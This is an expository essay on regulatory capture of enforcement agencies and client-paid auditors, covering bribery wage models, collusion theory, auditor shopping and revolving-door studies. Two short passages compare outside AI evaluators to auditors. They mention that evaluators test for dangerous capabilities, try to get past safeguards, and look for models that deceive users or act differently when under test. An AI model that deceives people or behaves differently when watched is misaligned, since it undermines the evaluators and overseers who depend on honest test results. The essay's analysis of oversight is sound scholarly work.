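# Regulatory capture of enforcement agencies and the role of third-party auditors

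## What it means for enforcement to be captured, and who outside auditors are

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator persistently serves the interests of the firms it regulates, against the public purpose of the rules. Enforcement is captured when this happens in the regulator's work of inspecting, investigating and punishing firms. It can happen even if no rule changes, because a rule binds a firm only if someone inspects the firm, records what they find and holds it to account. Reformers often propose third-party auditors, inspectors who are part of neither the firm nor the state, to keep this work honest. But many of these auditors are chosen and paid by the firms they audit, so they are open to capture too.

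### Strict rules, weak enforcement

Early writers on capture worried mostly about whole agencies and the rules they made. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the American political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle of agencies. As Reiss (2012) summarizes it in *The Benefits of Capture*, an agency starts out vigorous, the coalition that fought for it drifts away, and its officials end up treating the industry's interests as their own. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, found no mechanism in this account. He argued that an industry strong enough to take over an agency should have been strong enough to stop its creation. He also objected that the account didn't predict who would win when one agency oversaw rival industries, as the Interstate Commerce Commission oversaw railroads, truckers and barge lines.

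The economist Stigler had already offered a different account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries as a rule want regulation from the start, acquire it and shape it mainly for their own benefit, so they have nothing to take over later. The state can compel people, which no firm can, and industries want to use that power to get subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices. Stigler's main worked example was truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

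The truck weight limits are an example of captured rule-writing, and honest enforcement makes it worse, because the more faithfully officers weighed trucks, the more they helped the railroads. When enforcement is captured, firms escape a rule that may be sound. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, include both cases by defining capture to cover regulation "in law or application". They use "corrosive capture" to mean that firms bring about weaker rules, or weaker application of the rules, than the legislature intended. They observe that much if not most of the discussion of capture in recent decades has concerned this kind, whereas Stigler's generation worried about barriers to entry.

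An inspectorate can weaken enforcement of a strict legal limit on a factory's dust without any change to the statute. It can visit every third year instead of twice a year, and telephone beforehand. Its inspector can take the measurement on a day when the kiln is cold, record a serious breach as a minor one, or send a letter of advice where the law allows a fine. If a fine does follow, the agency's lawyers can settle for a tenth of it. These choices also make the official record look better, because the agency files a mild finding as evidence of a fairly clean factory, and anyone who later counts violations will conclude that the rule is working.

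In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of early capture, shows only what one interested observer expected of the commission, not how it behaved.

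### Incentives, patronage and embedding

Firms influence enforcers in three main ways, and the plainest is to offer incentives such as pay, bribes, gifts or the prospect of a job. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil and gas in the United States until 2010, ran a programme that collected the government's royalties as oil and gas, which it then sold. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in the programme had accepted food, drink and lodging from the companies they dealt with, and Reiss notes evidence that they let companies change bids after winning them. These officials sold oil and did not inspect rigs, so the gifts are a weak explanation for the explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, though they became a common one. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, puts more weight on the agency's double mandate to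 promote drilling and to police it, a conflict that would have existed even without the gifts.

Patronage is the appointment, posting or promotion of officials as a political or personal favour, which leaves them dependent on whoever granted it. Shapiro describes a version of it at the top of US agencies, where business interests can press the White House to appoint administrators hostile to the agency's mission. At a lower level, a governor in debt to a quarry owner might make the owner's nominee chief mines inspector. The inspector takes no bribes but knows that the job lasts only as long as the quarry has no trouble. Because the official is loyal to the patron, firms without influence over the patron may still be inspected as harshly as before.

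Embedding means placing an overseer inside a firm, or in lasting close contact with it. In 2007 it came out that many Southwest Airlines planes were in breach of an airworthiness directive, a safety order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently given warning as early as 2003. Reiss traces the failure to enforce the directive to the close relationship between the airline's senior managers and the FAA's principal maintenance inspector; FAA staff even told Southwest when inspections were coming. In March 2008 the agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty.

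Long contact with an industry can also influence an official without any exchange of favours. In cultural capture, an official adopts the industry's view through shared identity, respect or personal ties. Carpenter and Moss note that such officials may not realise how far their behaviour has shifted. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct things that people often group together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the particular problems homes faced in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. A shift in attitude therefore does not always lead to lax inspection, and an inspector who sympathises with a struggling home may still report its violations.

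### When leniency counts as capture

Establishing capture requires evidence of a harmful outcome, influence by the regulated firm, and a mechanism that links them. The Southwest case has all three: the cracked planes that kept flying, the managers' access to the inspector in charge, and the tip-offs. Other well-known cases have only some. In 2001 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and a few months later the SEC's enforcement director took a job at the bank. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cites the episode as an example of why anecdotes are not proof. The job offers an obvious possible mechanism, but the sequence alone does not establish that the inquiry should have continued or that the job influenced the decision to drop it. According to AMSJ's *Managing Regulatory Capture in Mine Safety Inspection*, a Queensland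 inquiry described the closeness of state mines inspectors to mining companies as potentially "fertile ground for regulatory capture" but lacked the evidence for a firm judgement.

Scholars disagree about how much evidence is needed to show that an agency has been captured. Carpenter and Moss require an explicit and contestable account of the public interest, a demonstrated shift away from it towards the industry, and proof that the industry meant to cause the shift and acted to do so. They suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines off the main routes for decades, is the nearest thing to a full case in the United States, but even there they find intent and action hard to prove. They accept that so strict a standard may miss real cases. Shapiro would instead presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, and leave the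 agency to rebut the charge.

Requiring intent excludes too many cases of captured enforcement. An inspector can come to see things as a firm does without anyone at the firm planning it, and the cracks still go unrepaired. Shapiro's presumption includes too many cases, because nearly every firm favours leniency and leniency can have innocent causes. Carpenter (2013) points out more generally in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes may reflect, among other things, a real overlap between public and industry interests.

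A lack of money can also weaken enforcement. Ten inspectors responsible for a thousand sites will make few visits, whether or not they favor the industry. The industry may still be responsible, because firms can lobby legislators to keep the agency's budget small, and Shapiro counts the defunding of agencies among the pathways to capture. In that case, the firms are influencing the legislature, so replacing the inspectors would not solve the problem.

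Leniency can also be good judgement. Since 1975 the FAA, whose oversight of Southwest failed, has waived most penalties for airlines and staff who report safety problems. The programme has brought in roughly 900,000 reports, by one scholar's count, with information that government auditors thought the FAA could not have obtained any other way, though cynics could call the waivers a gift to the industry. Reiss does not credit the programme with the long fall in fatal accidents, which had many causes, but sees no sign that it did harm.

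In the 1980s, mines inspectors in New South Wales practised what Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, call "negotiated non-compliance", a style verging on capture. In 1996, four men at the Gretley colliery drowned after breaking through into old flooded workings, and political pressure pushed the inspectorate into a much tougher prosecution policy. From interviews at 13 mines, and with inspectors and union officials, Gunningham and Sinclair concluded that the new policy could be just as counterproductive, because companies withheld information and held back on investigating their own accidents. Mine managers had reasons to dislike prosecution, and there were no comparable injury statistics from before the disaster to check their complaints against. Still, the case suggests that a high number of prosecutions does not necessarily mean an agency is enforcing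 the law well.

Comparing enforcement across firms is one way to tell capture from a lack of money. A lack of money should weaken enforcement for all firms, whereas capture should weaken it most for firms with ties to the inspectors. If inspectors are captured, an unannounced second visit by an outsider should also find violations that the first inspector left out.

### Who audits, and on what terms

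An audit here means an examination of a firm against a standard, ending in a report. Internal auditors are the firm's employees. They know the firm better than outsiders do and can look at almost anything, but they answer to the managers whose work they examine. Government inspectors usually have a legal right of entry and can start proceedings that can lead to a penalty, but they are open to all the pressures described above. Third-party auditors are private, and the law, a customer or an insurer may require a firm to have one. They are outside the civil service, so a minister cannot reward or punish them with a posting, and a state short of inspectors can use them in large numbers. However, in the most common arrangement, the client-pays audit, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor.

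So the label "independent" says little until one knows the terms of the work. Five questions bring them out:

1. Who chooses the auditor? A firm with a free choice can go auditor shopping, which means looking for the auditor most likely to give a favourable report.

2. Who pays? It matters too whether the fee, or the next contract, depends on what the auditor finds.

3. What may the auditor see? An auditor who reads the documents a firm hands over is doing a different job from one who can arrive unannounced, take samples and talk to staff alone.

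4. Who may publish? If the firm controls the report, it can bury a bad one, or release only the kind half.

5. Who checks the auditor? The usual tool is a backcheck, an unannounced repeat measurement by someone else.

For an internal audit, the answer to nearly all of these questions is the firm. Third-party audits vary far more, and the answer can differ from one question to the next. For instance, a regulator could assign auditors by lottery and pay them from a pool funded by all the firms, so that the industry still pays but no firm picks its own auditor.

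Outside evaluators of AI do a related job. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, give them access to a model before or after release. The evaluators test whether it can do dangerous things, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and try to get past the safeguards meant to prevent this. They may also look for signs that the model deceives its users or behaves differently when it appears to be under test, and some review the developer's own safety evidence. Evaluators work for nonprofits, companies and government institutes, so not all of them are strictly third parties. The model usually runs on the developer's computers, so what evaluators may see depends unusually heavily on the developer's goodwill. Evaluators cannot fine anyone, so a finding has consequences only if the developer acts on it, the evaluator can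 publish it or a regulator takes it up.

Several kinds of evidence bear on when inspectors and auditors stay honest, and each has different strengths. Formal models predict what a self-interested inspector would do at a given wage and risk of exposure. They can show that a scheme fails on its own assumptions, but not how many real inspectors fit those assumptions. Career and appointment records cover thousands of officials and can link job moves to fines, but the people who leave for industry may have been different all along. Researchers who follow inspectors at work can observe how closeness to the people they inspect affects them, but only in a handful of places. Experiments come nearest to isolating a cause, at least within one setting; the best known changed how environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were chosen and paid. Comparing auditors' reports with backchecks shows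 how far the auditors shade their findings, but not why. Disaster inquiries can often compel testimony and documents that no researcher would obtain, and can reconstruct a failure almost day by day. But they are held only after a disaster, so they miss inspectors who were just as lenient at sites where nothing went wrong.

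## Models of corruptible inspectors and client-paid auditors

Economists usually model an inspector as someone who weighs the income from an honest career against the income from a bribe. Becker and Stigler gave this model its standard form in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), where they asked how much a government must pay its enforcers to make refusing bribes more profitable than taking them.

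### The wage that keeps an inspector honest

Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the model as follows, with some of the symbols changed here. An inspector earns a wage w and could earn w0 in another job. A firm offers a bribe b to overlook a violation. With probability p the government finds out, and the inspector loses both the job and the bribe and goes back to earning w0. Otherwise the inspector keeps the wage and the bribe. The expected income from taking the bribe is therefore p·w0 + (1 − p)(w + b), and honesty pays at least as well when

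w ≥ p·w0 + (1 − p)(w + b).

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides leaves p·w on the left and p·w0 + (1 − p)b on the right. Moving p·w0 across and dividing by p gives the wage condition:

w − w0 ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

The left-hand side is the wage premium, or how much more an inspector earns than in the next-best job. The right-hand side is the bribe multiplied by the odds of not being caught.

For a bribe of 10,000, the premium has to be 10,000 × 0.8/0.2 = 40,000 if the government catches one bribe-taker in five (p = 0.2), and 10,000 if it catches one in two. The premium is 190,000 when p is 0.05 and about 1,100 when p is 0.9, and it falls steeply at first and then much more slowly. Better detection therefore lowers the premium far more for a government that rarely catches bribe-takers than for one that already catches most of them.

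The 40,000 is the total the inspector stands to lose, so a government can spread it over a career. An inspector with ten years left needs roughly 4,000 a year, ignoring interest. By the last year only 4,000 is still at stake, so inspectors close to retirement are the cheapest to bribe, unless they would also forfeit a pension.

The premium also depends on the assumption that a caught inspector loses the bribe. Some bribes cannot be returned, such as a holiday already taken or a job the firm has given to the inspector's nephew. If the inspector keeps b either way, the premium becomes b/p, which is 50,000 instead of 40,000 when p is 0.2, and 20,000 instead of 10,000 when p is 0.5.

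p is the chance that someone discovers the bribe, proves it and dismisses the inspector, not just the chance of an audit. The audits in Olken's trial on Indonesian village roads mostly found paperwork faults that could not support a prosecution. w0 depends on the industry as well as the government. If firms pay former inspectors well, w0 rises and the premium shrinks, even if the government changes nothing.

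A large premium makes inspection an attractive job at the taxpayer's expense. Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job for b(1 − p)/p, so that over a career the inspector earns no more than the market wage. The entry fee works as a bond. In theory, the government could cut monitoring almost to nothing, raise the fee as p fell, and still deter bribery at hardly any cost to society. Olken explains that this fails in practice because a state holding large entry fees has an incentive to dismiss inspectors without cause. It could then sell the posts again. Where ministers already sell posts for their own gain, it would also be hard to tell the official fee from the unofficial one.

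Becker and Stigler also made an early economic case for private enforcement, in which enforcers would live on the fines they won and so have little reason to take a bribe smaller than the fine. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed. One danger is that enforcers who keep the fines will accuse innocent firms. Client-paid audits have the opposite problem, since an inspector who finds a violation risks losing income.

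### Who takes the job, and what colleagues do

Some people would refuse a bribe even if taking it were profitable. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, account for this by subtracting a personal cost of dishonesty, d, from the bribe, b, so that the required premium becomes (b − d)(1 − p)/p. If the bribe is 10,000 and p is 0.2, an inspector with a d of 4,000 needs a premium of 24,000 instead of 40,000.

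This small change has a large effect on recruitment. If the premium is high enough to deter everyone, the job is equally attractive to honest and dishonest people. If it isn't, the job is worth more to people with a low d, because they will also collect bribes, and the inspectorate may gradually fill up with them. A pay rise that would have kept earlier inspectors honest may then fail. Besley and McLaren (1993) compare three ways to pay tax inspectors who might be corrupt. The government can match the wage they could earn elsewhere, pay enough to deter bribery, or pay so little that only dishonest people apply. The last option can make sense for a treasury that can't catch bribe-takers, because it saves on salaries.

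In another version of the model, Olken supposes that the chance of detection, p, falls as more officials become corrupt. If c is the corrupt share and p = 1 − c, the premium required to deter a bribe b is b·c/(1 − c). With a bribe of 10,000 and a premium of 10,000, officials do better by staying honest if fewer than half of them are corrupt, and by taking bribes if more than half are. Two inspectorates with the same pay and rules could therefore settle at opposite extremes, and a temporary crackdown that cut the corrupt share from 60% to 40% could have a permanent effect. The linear relation between c and p is assumed for convenience, and the argument applies only where colleagues are the people likely to report a bribe.

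A crackdown in Buenos Aires provides some evidence on wages. In 1996 the city began to monitor what its public hospitals paid for basic supplies, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared prices for identical goods. Olken and Pande report that prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, then rose again to about 10% below their old level. Hospitals with better-paid procurement officers did not get lower prices while monitoring was most intense, but they did once it slackened. This fits the wage condition quite well. The required premium is close to zero when detection is nearly certain and larger than ordinary pay differences when detection is very unlikely, so wages should matter mainly in between. But the study covered buyers rather than inspectors, in a single city, and their wages did not change during it, so better-paying hospitals may have differed in other ways.

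An official can also act honestly now to protect future bribes. Niehaus and Sukhtankar found this in an Indian rural employment programme that paid daily wages on some projects and piece rates on others. When a rise in the daily wage made the daily-wage projects more lucrative to steal from, theft on the piece-rate projects fell by 80%. An inspector with a steady income from small favours may likewise refuse a large, risky one, which would look like integrity to outsiders.

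### Firms that pay for silence

Becker and Stigler take the size of the inspector's bribe as given. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled where the bribe comes from. His model has three parties: a principal who sets the terms, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes obtains evidence about the agent and can hide it. The agent gains if the evidence stays hidden, and will pay the supervisor up to the amount of that gain. To get the evidence, the principal must make reporting it worth at least as much to the supervisor as hiding it.

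Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied this to regulators, with Congress as the principal and an industry as the agent. In an example with invented numbers, a power company could run its network for 80 million a year but persuades Congress that it needs 100 million. If Congress sets a fixed price of 100 million, the company keeps the extra 20 million. If the regulator can prove the true figure, the company would therefore spend up to 20 million to keep it hidden. Suppose covert favours are worth only half their cost to the regulator, because the company has to disguise them as dinners or consulting work. Congress must then offer the regulator at least 10 million for the proof.

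Alternatively, Congress can reduce the company's stake in hiding information. If it reimburses the company's actual spending and lets it keep only a quarter of any saving, that stake drops to 5 million and the reward needed drops to 2.5 million. Laffont and Tirole conclude that organisations should respond to the danger of capture by reducing the stakes of interest groups, and that this danger leads to weaker incentives for firms. However, a company that keeps only a quarter of its savings will try less hard to save.

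They also find that an interest group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation under which Congress knows much less than the industry does. In this model, the regulator can help a group by withholding information from Congress, which is worth buying only for a group that gains when Congress stays uninformed.

In inspection, the stake is what the firm loses if the inspector files an honest report. The stake is very large when a factory needs a certificate to stay open. Graduated penalties make it smaller, but they also deter less.

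*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) examines the same trade-off for auditors. Shareholders use an auditor's report to hold a manager to account, and the manager may bribe the auditor. A harsher punishment raises the bribe the manager will offer, and so the cost of preventing collusion. The harshest possible deterrence therefore isn't the best policy in their model, even if punishments have no upper limit and auditing costs nothing. Under the wage condition, if a firm will pay up to the full fine, doubling the fine from 10,000 to 20,000 doubles the premium an inspector needs, from 40,000 to 80,000 at p = 0.2. Raising fines without changing inspectors' pay or detection may therefore increase bribery. Kofman and Lawarree also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose, so very light penalties make the audit pointless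 too.

They then distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, from external auditors, who cost money but don't collude. An external auditor can be worth paying for as a check on the internal one. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an honest report costs a cheating manager 100,000, so the manager will pay the internal auditor up to that much for a clean report. The owner could match this with a reward of 100,000 for each adverse report, or send an outsider, at 20,000 a visit, to recheck some of the clean reports. If exposure would cost the internal auditor the bribe and 150,000 in future earnings, then by the wage condition, rechecking 40% of clean reports is enough to deter the bribe, at an average cost of 8,000 per clean report.

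If ten managers in a hundred cheat, the rewards cost 1 million, and rechecking 40% of the other ninety reports costs 720,000. If only five cheat, the rewards cost 500,000 and the rechecks 760,000. Rechecks by the outsider are therefore the better choice where violations are common, visits are cheap, or an honest report would cost the manager a lot. Rewards are better where violations are rare, provided the internal auditor can't invent violations.

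These results depend on an external auditor who doesn't collude. That assumption is reasonable in a model about shareholders, but it rules out the collusion that makes client-paid audits a problem. Even if every auditor can be corrupted, sending a second auditor can still help as long as the first doesn't know whether there is a second, because the first then can't safely sell a clean report.

A firm can also bribe an inspector not to inspect. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor whom the agent pays in advance not to monitor. They show that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Many inspections don't meet that condition. Sampling a chimney takes a day and expensive equipment, and an inspector who skips it leaves no false measurement for a backcheck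 to expose. A regulator would have to check that visits happened as well as that reports are accurate.

Tolerating some collusion is sometimes cheaper than preventing it. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarree consider a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter collusion, the principal must reward every auditor for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. With the premium of 40,000 from the earlier example and one dishonest auditor in ten, the principal spends 400,000 to stop one bribe-taker. Allowing collusion saves this money but makes audits less of a threat to managers. An agency that knew more about its staff, for instance from backchecks, could avoid much of this dilemma.

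### Officials who avoid complaints

An inspector who takes no bribes can still go easy on firms. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) models public-spirited officials who want to avoid criticism to protect their professional reputations. The regulated firm usually knows whether a decision was correct, but it complains only about mistakes that hurt it. An official who will soon be looking for another job therefore has a reason to rule for the firm more often than the facts justify. An inspector who wrongly accuses a factory can expect an appeal and perhaps a call from the minister's office, but a missed violation may go unnoticed for years.

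Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States, whose members serve terms of different lengths in different states. Longer terms were associated with more reviews of the companies' rates and with lower household bills. States that chose long terms may have differed in other respects, so the association doesn't prove that the terms caused the difference. But it is a reason to be careful with short terms, which people who worry about capture tend to recommend because they give the industry less time to win an official over. Short terms also mean that officials need the industry's good opinion sooner.

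Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, propose adding a party that will complain about leniency, to offset one-sided complaints about strictness. They start from the idea that an inspector and a firm that meet repeatedly can both gain from cooperating. The firm complies without being forced to, the inspector forgives honest mistakes, and each can punish the other later for cheating. However, the familiarity and discretion that make this possible also make capture and corruption possible. Limiting discretion, rotating staff and giving an agency several industries to oversee are the standard precautions against capture, but they get in the way of cooperation.

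They would instead empower a public-interest group, such as a trade union in a mine or a residents' association near a chemical works, to watch the regulator as well as the firm. The group would see the information that the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and be able to bring a prosecution if the regulator won't. This raises p in the wage condition, because someone outside the agency can now read the file. It also raises the total bribe needed, since the firm has to buy off two parties instead of one. Leaver's cautious official can now expect criticism for being too soft.

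Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. A plausible example is an inspector who overlooks a technical breach because the firm has promised a safety improvement that the law doesn't require.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups, and that their scheme is therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The objection is fair when applied to the watching group itself. A union may trade its right to prosecute for better pay, and a residents' association may accept a new sports hall from the chemical works. But much of the scheme's benefit comes from the group's access to the file, and a group with access but no power to prosecute would have less to trade. The scheme also needs a group competent to read the file, and many regulated activities don't have one.

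### What an auditor risks by pleasing the client

A client doesn't need to bribe an auditor it can replace. It can legally stop buying audits from that auditor, who knows this from the start and stands to lose the profit from keeping the client.

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, explains why that profit exists and what might offset its influence. Learning a new client's business is expensive, and after the first year the incumbent auditor has already paid for it. Rivals haven't, so the incumbent can charge more than its yearly costs without being undercut. It loses this profit if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage over the auditor. But the auditor also profits from its other clients, some of whom would leave if its dishonesty came to light. That profit serves as collateral, and a large audit firm has more of it. Suppose each client is worth 60,000 in future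 profit and a scandal drives away a third of them. An auditor with 100 clients would lose 2 million and one with five clients would lose 100,000, for the same gain from pleasing one of them. DeAngelo concludes that larger audit firms will be more independent.

One weakness of the argument is that the collateral belongs to the whole firm, while the decision may lie with one partner whose bonus depends on one client. The argument also holds only if reputable auditors can charge more than others. If enough newcomers can compete away the extra profits, the collateral disappears, much as the wage premium disappears if industry pays former inspectors as well as the government does.

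In financial auditing, a company that wants to borrow has some reason to hire a strict auditor, because lenders will trust its accounts. A factory that needs a certificate to keep its permit only needs to pass, so an auditor known to be lenient may attract more of these clients. That reputation then rewards dishonest audits unless a regulator or a buyer punishes the auditor.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model credit rating agencies that are paid by the issuers whose bonds they grade. An agency can understate a bond's risk to win business, and an issuer can approach several agencies and buy only the most favourable ratings. Some investors take ratings at face value and others are more wary. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting and when agencies lose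 less from being found out, and they argue that both conditions are more likely in a boom. They also find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single one, because the issuer can shop between them.

Auditor shopping does damage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that each auditor has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of mistakenly passing a bad factory. If the factory can hire five auditors and show the regulator only the best result, its chance of a clean report rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For credit ratings, Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the proposed rating and that agencies be required to disclose every rating they produce. With both rules in place, an issuer gains nothing by rejecting a bad rating, and an agency gains nothing by inflating one. Both are needed because an issuer that has paid in advance could still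 hide a bad rating, and an agency that must disclose its ratings could still inflate one to win the fee.

### A simple test for shading a report

It is possible to put the auditor's choice into one line. To shade a report is to make it kinder than the evidence. Shading pays if

(chance of losing the client) × (future profit from the client) > (chance of exposure) × (penalty).

The chance of losing the client here means the extra chance that an honest report creates, since some clients leave anyway. The penalty includes fines, damages, a lost licence and any other clients who leave. The figures below are invented. An honest report creates a 50% chance of losing a client worth 60,000 in future profit, so shading the report is worth 30,000 to the auditor. Shading has a 2% chance of exposure and the penalty is 500,000, so it costs 10,000 on average, and a self-interested auditor does it. Each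 of the other rows changes one thing, and the last also limits what the auditor can pay.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Expected gain from shading | Expected cost of shading | Better for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor | 0.50 × 60,000 = 30,000 | 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 | Shade |
| Regulator assigns the auditor | 0.05 × 60,000 = 3,000 | 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000 | Report honestly |
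| Client chooses, with regular backchecks | 0.50 × 60,000 = 30,000 | 0.10 × 500,000 = 50,000 | Report honestly |
| Client chooses, with liability of 2 million | 0.50 × 60,000 = 30,000 | 0.02 × 2,000,000 = 40,000 | Report honestly |
| Liability of 2 million, but the auditor owns only 300,000 | 0.50 × 60,000 = 30,000 | 0.02 × 300,000 = 6,000 | Shade |

Assigning auditors reduces their gain from a false report, because an auditor the client can't dismiss loses very little business by reporting honestly. The example still includes a 5% chance of losing the client, who may lobby for a friendlier auditor next time. Assignment doesn't prevent bribes, so the wage condition still applies to them. It also gives auditors no reason to work hard. If nobody checks, an assigned auditor on a fixed fee profits most by never visiting the site. The official who assigns auditors needs monitoring too, and assigning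 them by lottery reduces the risk of abuse.

Backchecks raise the chance of exposure, and in this example the break-even point would be 6%. But a regulator that backchecks 10% of reports creates a much lower than 10% chance of exposure. Suppose it rechecks 30% of reports, a recheck detects the discrepancy 70% of the time, and the regulator acts on half of what it finds. The chance of consequences is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 10%. The detection rate can easily be much lower than 70%, because factories change from day to day and a repeat measurement a month later proves little about the first one.

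Liability raises the penalty, and it looks cheap because the state pays for lawyers only after something has gone wrong. But the penalty can't exceed what the auditor is able to pay, as the last row shows, which is another form of DeAngelo's point about small auditors. Courts also have to distinguish a deliberately biased report from an honest mistake. If penalties are severe, good auditors may refuse to take on the dirtiest factories, leaving them to auditors with little to lose. A regulator can reduce some of these problems by requiring auditors to carry insurance or post a bond.

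These measures work better together. When the regulator assigns auditors, it needs very few backchecks to make shading unprofitable. In the example, a chance of exposure just over 0.5 per cent is enough. Without assignment, the regulator has to maintain a much higher rate for as long as the scheme runs. Stricter rules also increase the need for these measures, as Kofman and Lawarree's result about punishment suggests. A factory that faces closure will dismiss an honest auditor more readily than one that faces a small fine, and will pay more for a helpful one.

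### Bias, friendship and access

These models all describe people who know they are doing something wrong and calculate whether to do it. Many lenient inspectors and auditors don't fit that description. An auditor who has worked with a client for years, and would find it inconvenient to think badly of it, may sincerely judge a doubtful figure acceptable. This auditor doesn't feel dishonest, so the personal cost of dishonesty, d, is zero, and the threat of exposure has little effect. Raising the penalty may then improve the auditor's notes but change little else. Backchecks are still useful because they compare the report with the site, regardless of the auditor's intentions. Assigning auditors to clients also helps if the bias comes from wanting to keep the client.

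Friendship is somewhat easier to fit into the formulas, but it raises the wage premium needed to prevent leniency. An inspector who likes the site manager gains something from being lenient, if only an easier working day, and keeps that benefit even if the agency finds out. The benefit is therefore like a bribe that a caught inspector keeps, and the required premium is b/p. There are also no payments for an investigator to trace. The same is true of cultural capture, and it is doubtful that any wage premium would sway an inspector who identifies with a whole industry.

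The third omission concerns auditors who take no money from the firm. Researchers, journalists and nonprofit inspectors often depend on the firm for site entry, internal data, or early access to a product, and the firm can end their work on it by withdrawing these. The shading inequality still applies, with the value of future access in place of future profit, so the left-hand side can be positive even if the auditor's fee is zero. Outside evaluators of AI models face this pressure. Paying their salaries from a common fund would remove the financial pressure, but the pressure to keep access would remain unless someone other than the firm decided who gets it.

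## Career and appointment records of enforcement officials

Officials who hope to work for the firms they police can make themselves attractive to those firms by going easy on them, which is what people usually fear from the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and its industry. They can also do it by enforcing the rules aggressively and well, because a firm in trouble with an agency will pay well for someone who knows the agency's rules and has won hard cases. Economists call this second idea the human-capital or "schooling" hypothesis. If it is right, the high outside pay that weakens an inspector's honesty under the wage condition also makes officials work harder while they are in government.

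Counting job moves can't show which of these ideas is right, because both predict many moves. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate posts at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one such person who had worked in a US executive agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left office within the previous two years, which Emery and Faccio read as a reward for knowledge. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026) covers the first job of every former civil servant in Japan. High-ranking officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely than others to join for-profit firms, and the firms profited from hiring them. Neither study shows how the officials had treated those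 firms beforehand, which would require linking each official's decisions to their next job.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

A US patent examiner decides how much legal protection an invention gets. The work resembles inspection, though examiners don't police anyone in the ordinary sense. A fairly junior official applies a legal standard to a firm's submission, supervisors mostly approve the result with little scrutiny, and the firm gains a lot from a lenient decision. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file patent applications, where a new patent attorney can earn $160,000. An examiner two years into the job earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000.

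Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, which they revised in 2024, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Each examiner deals with many law firms, so they could compare an examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications. This comparison is unusually clean because an examiner who is lenient with everybody doesn't distort the result, and because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't pick easy ones from a firm they like.

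Sixty-three percent of the patent applications succeeded. The success rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher when the law firm that filed the application later hired the examiner. The lower estimates come from comparing applications handled by the same examiner. Examiners were also more lenient toward firms they might have joined but didn't. Tabakovic and Wollmann found a grant rate about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the hiring firm's postal district.

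Admiration probably doesn't fully explain why examiners favoured firms they later worked for, though some may have applied to a firm because its applications had impressed them. The favour to future employers averaged about 7 points in years of weak private hiring and 16 points in years of strong hiring, and a firm's applications presumably don't get better because the job market does. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where such people tend to find work, while examiners who stayed did not. Those who left had chosen their universities before they read any applications. The favoured patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than comparable ones, and better applications should have led to more citations.

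Examiners also granted broader patents to firms that later hired them. They usually make applicants narrow their claims, which adds about 65 words to the shortest claim. When the firm later hired the examiner, the increase was roughly 12 to 14 words smaller.

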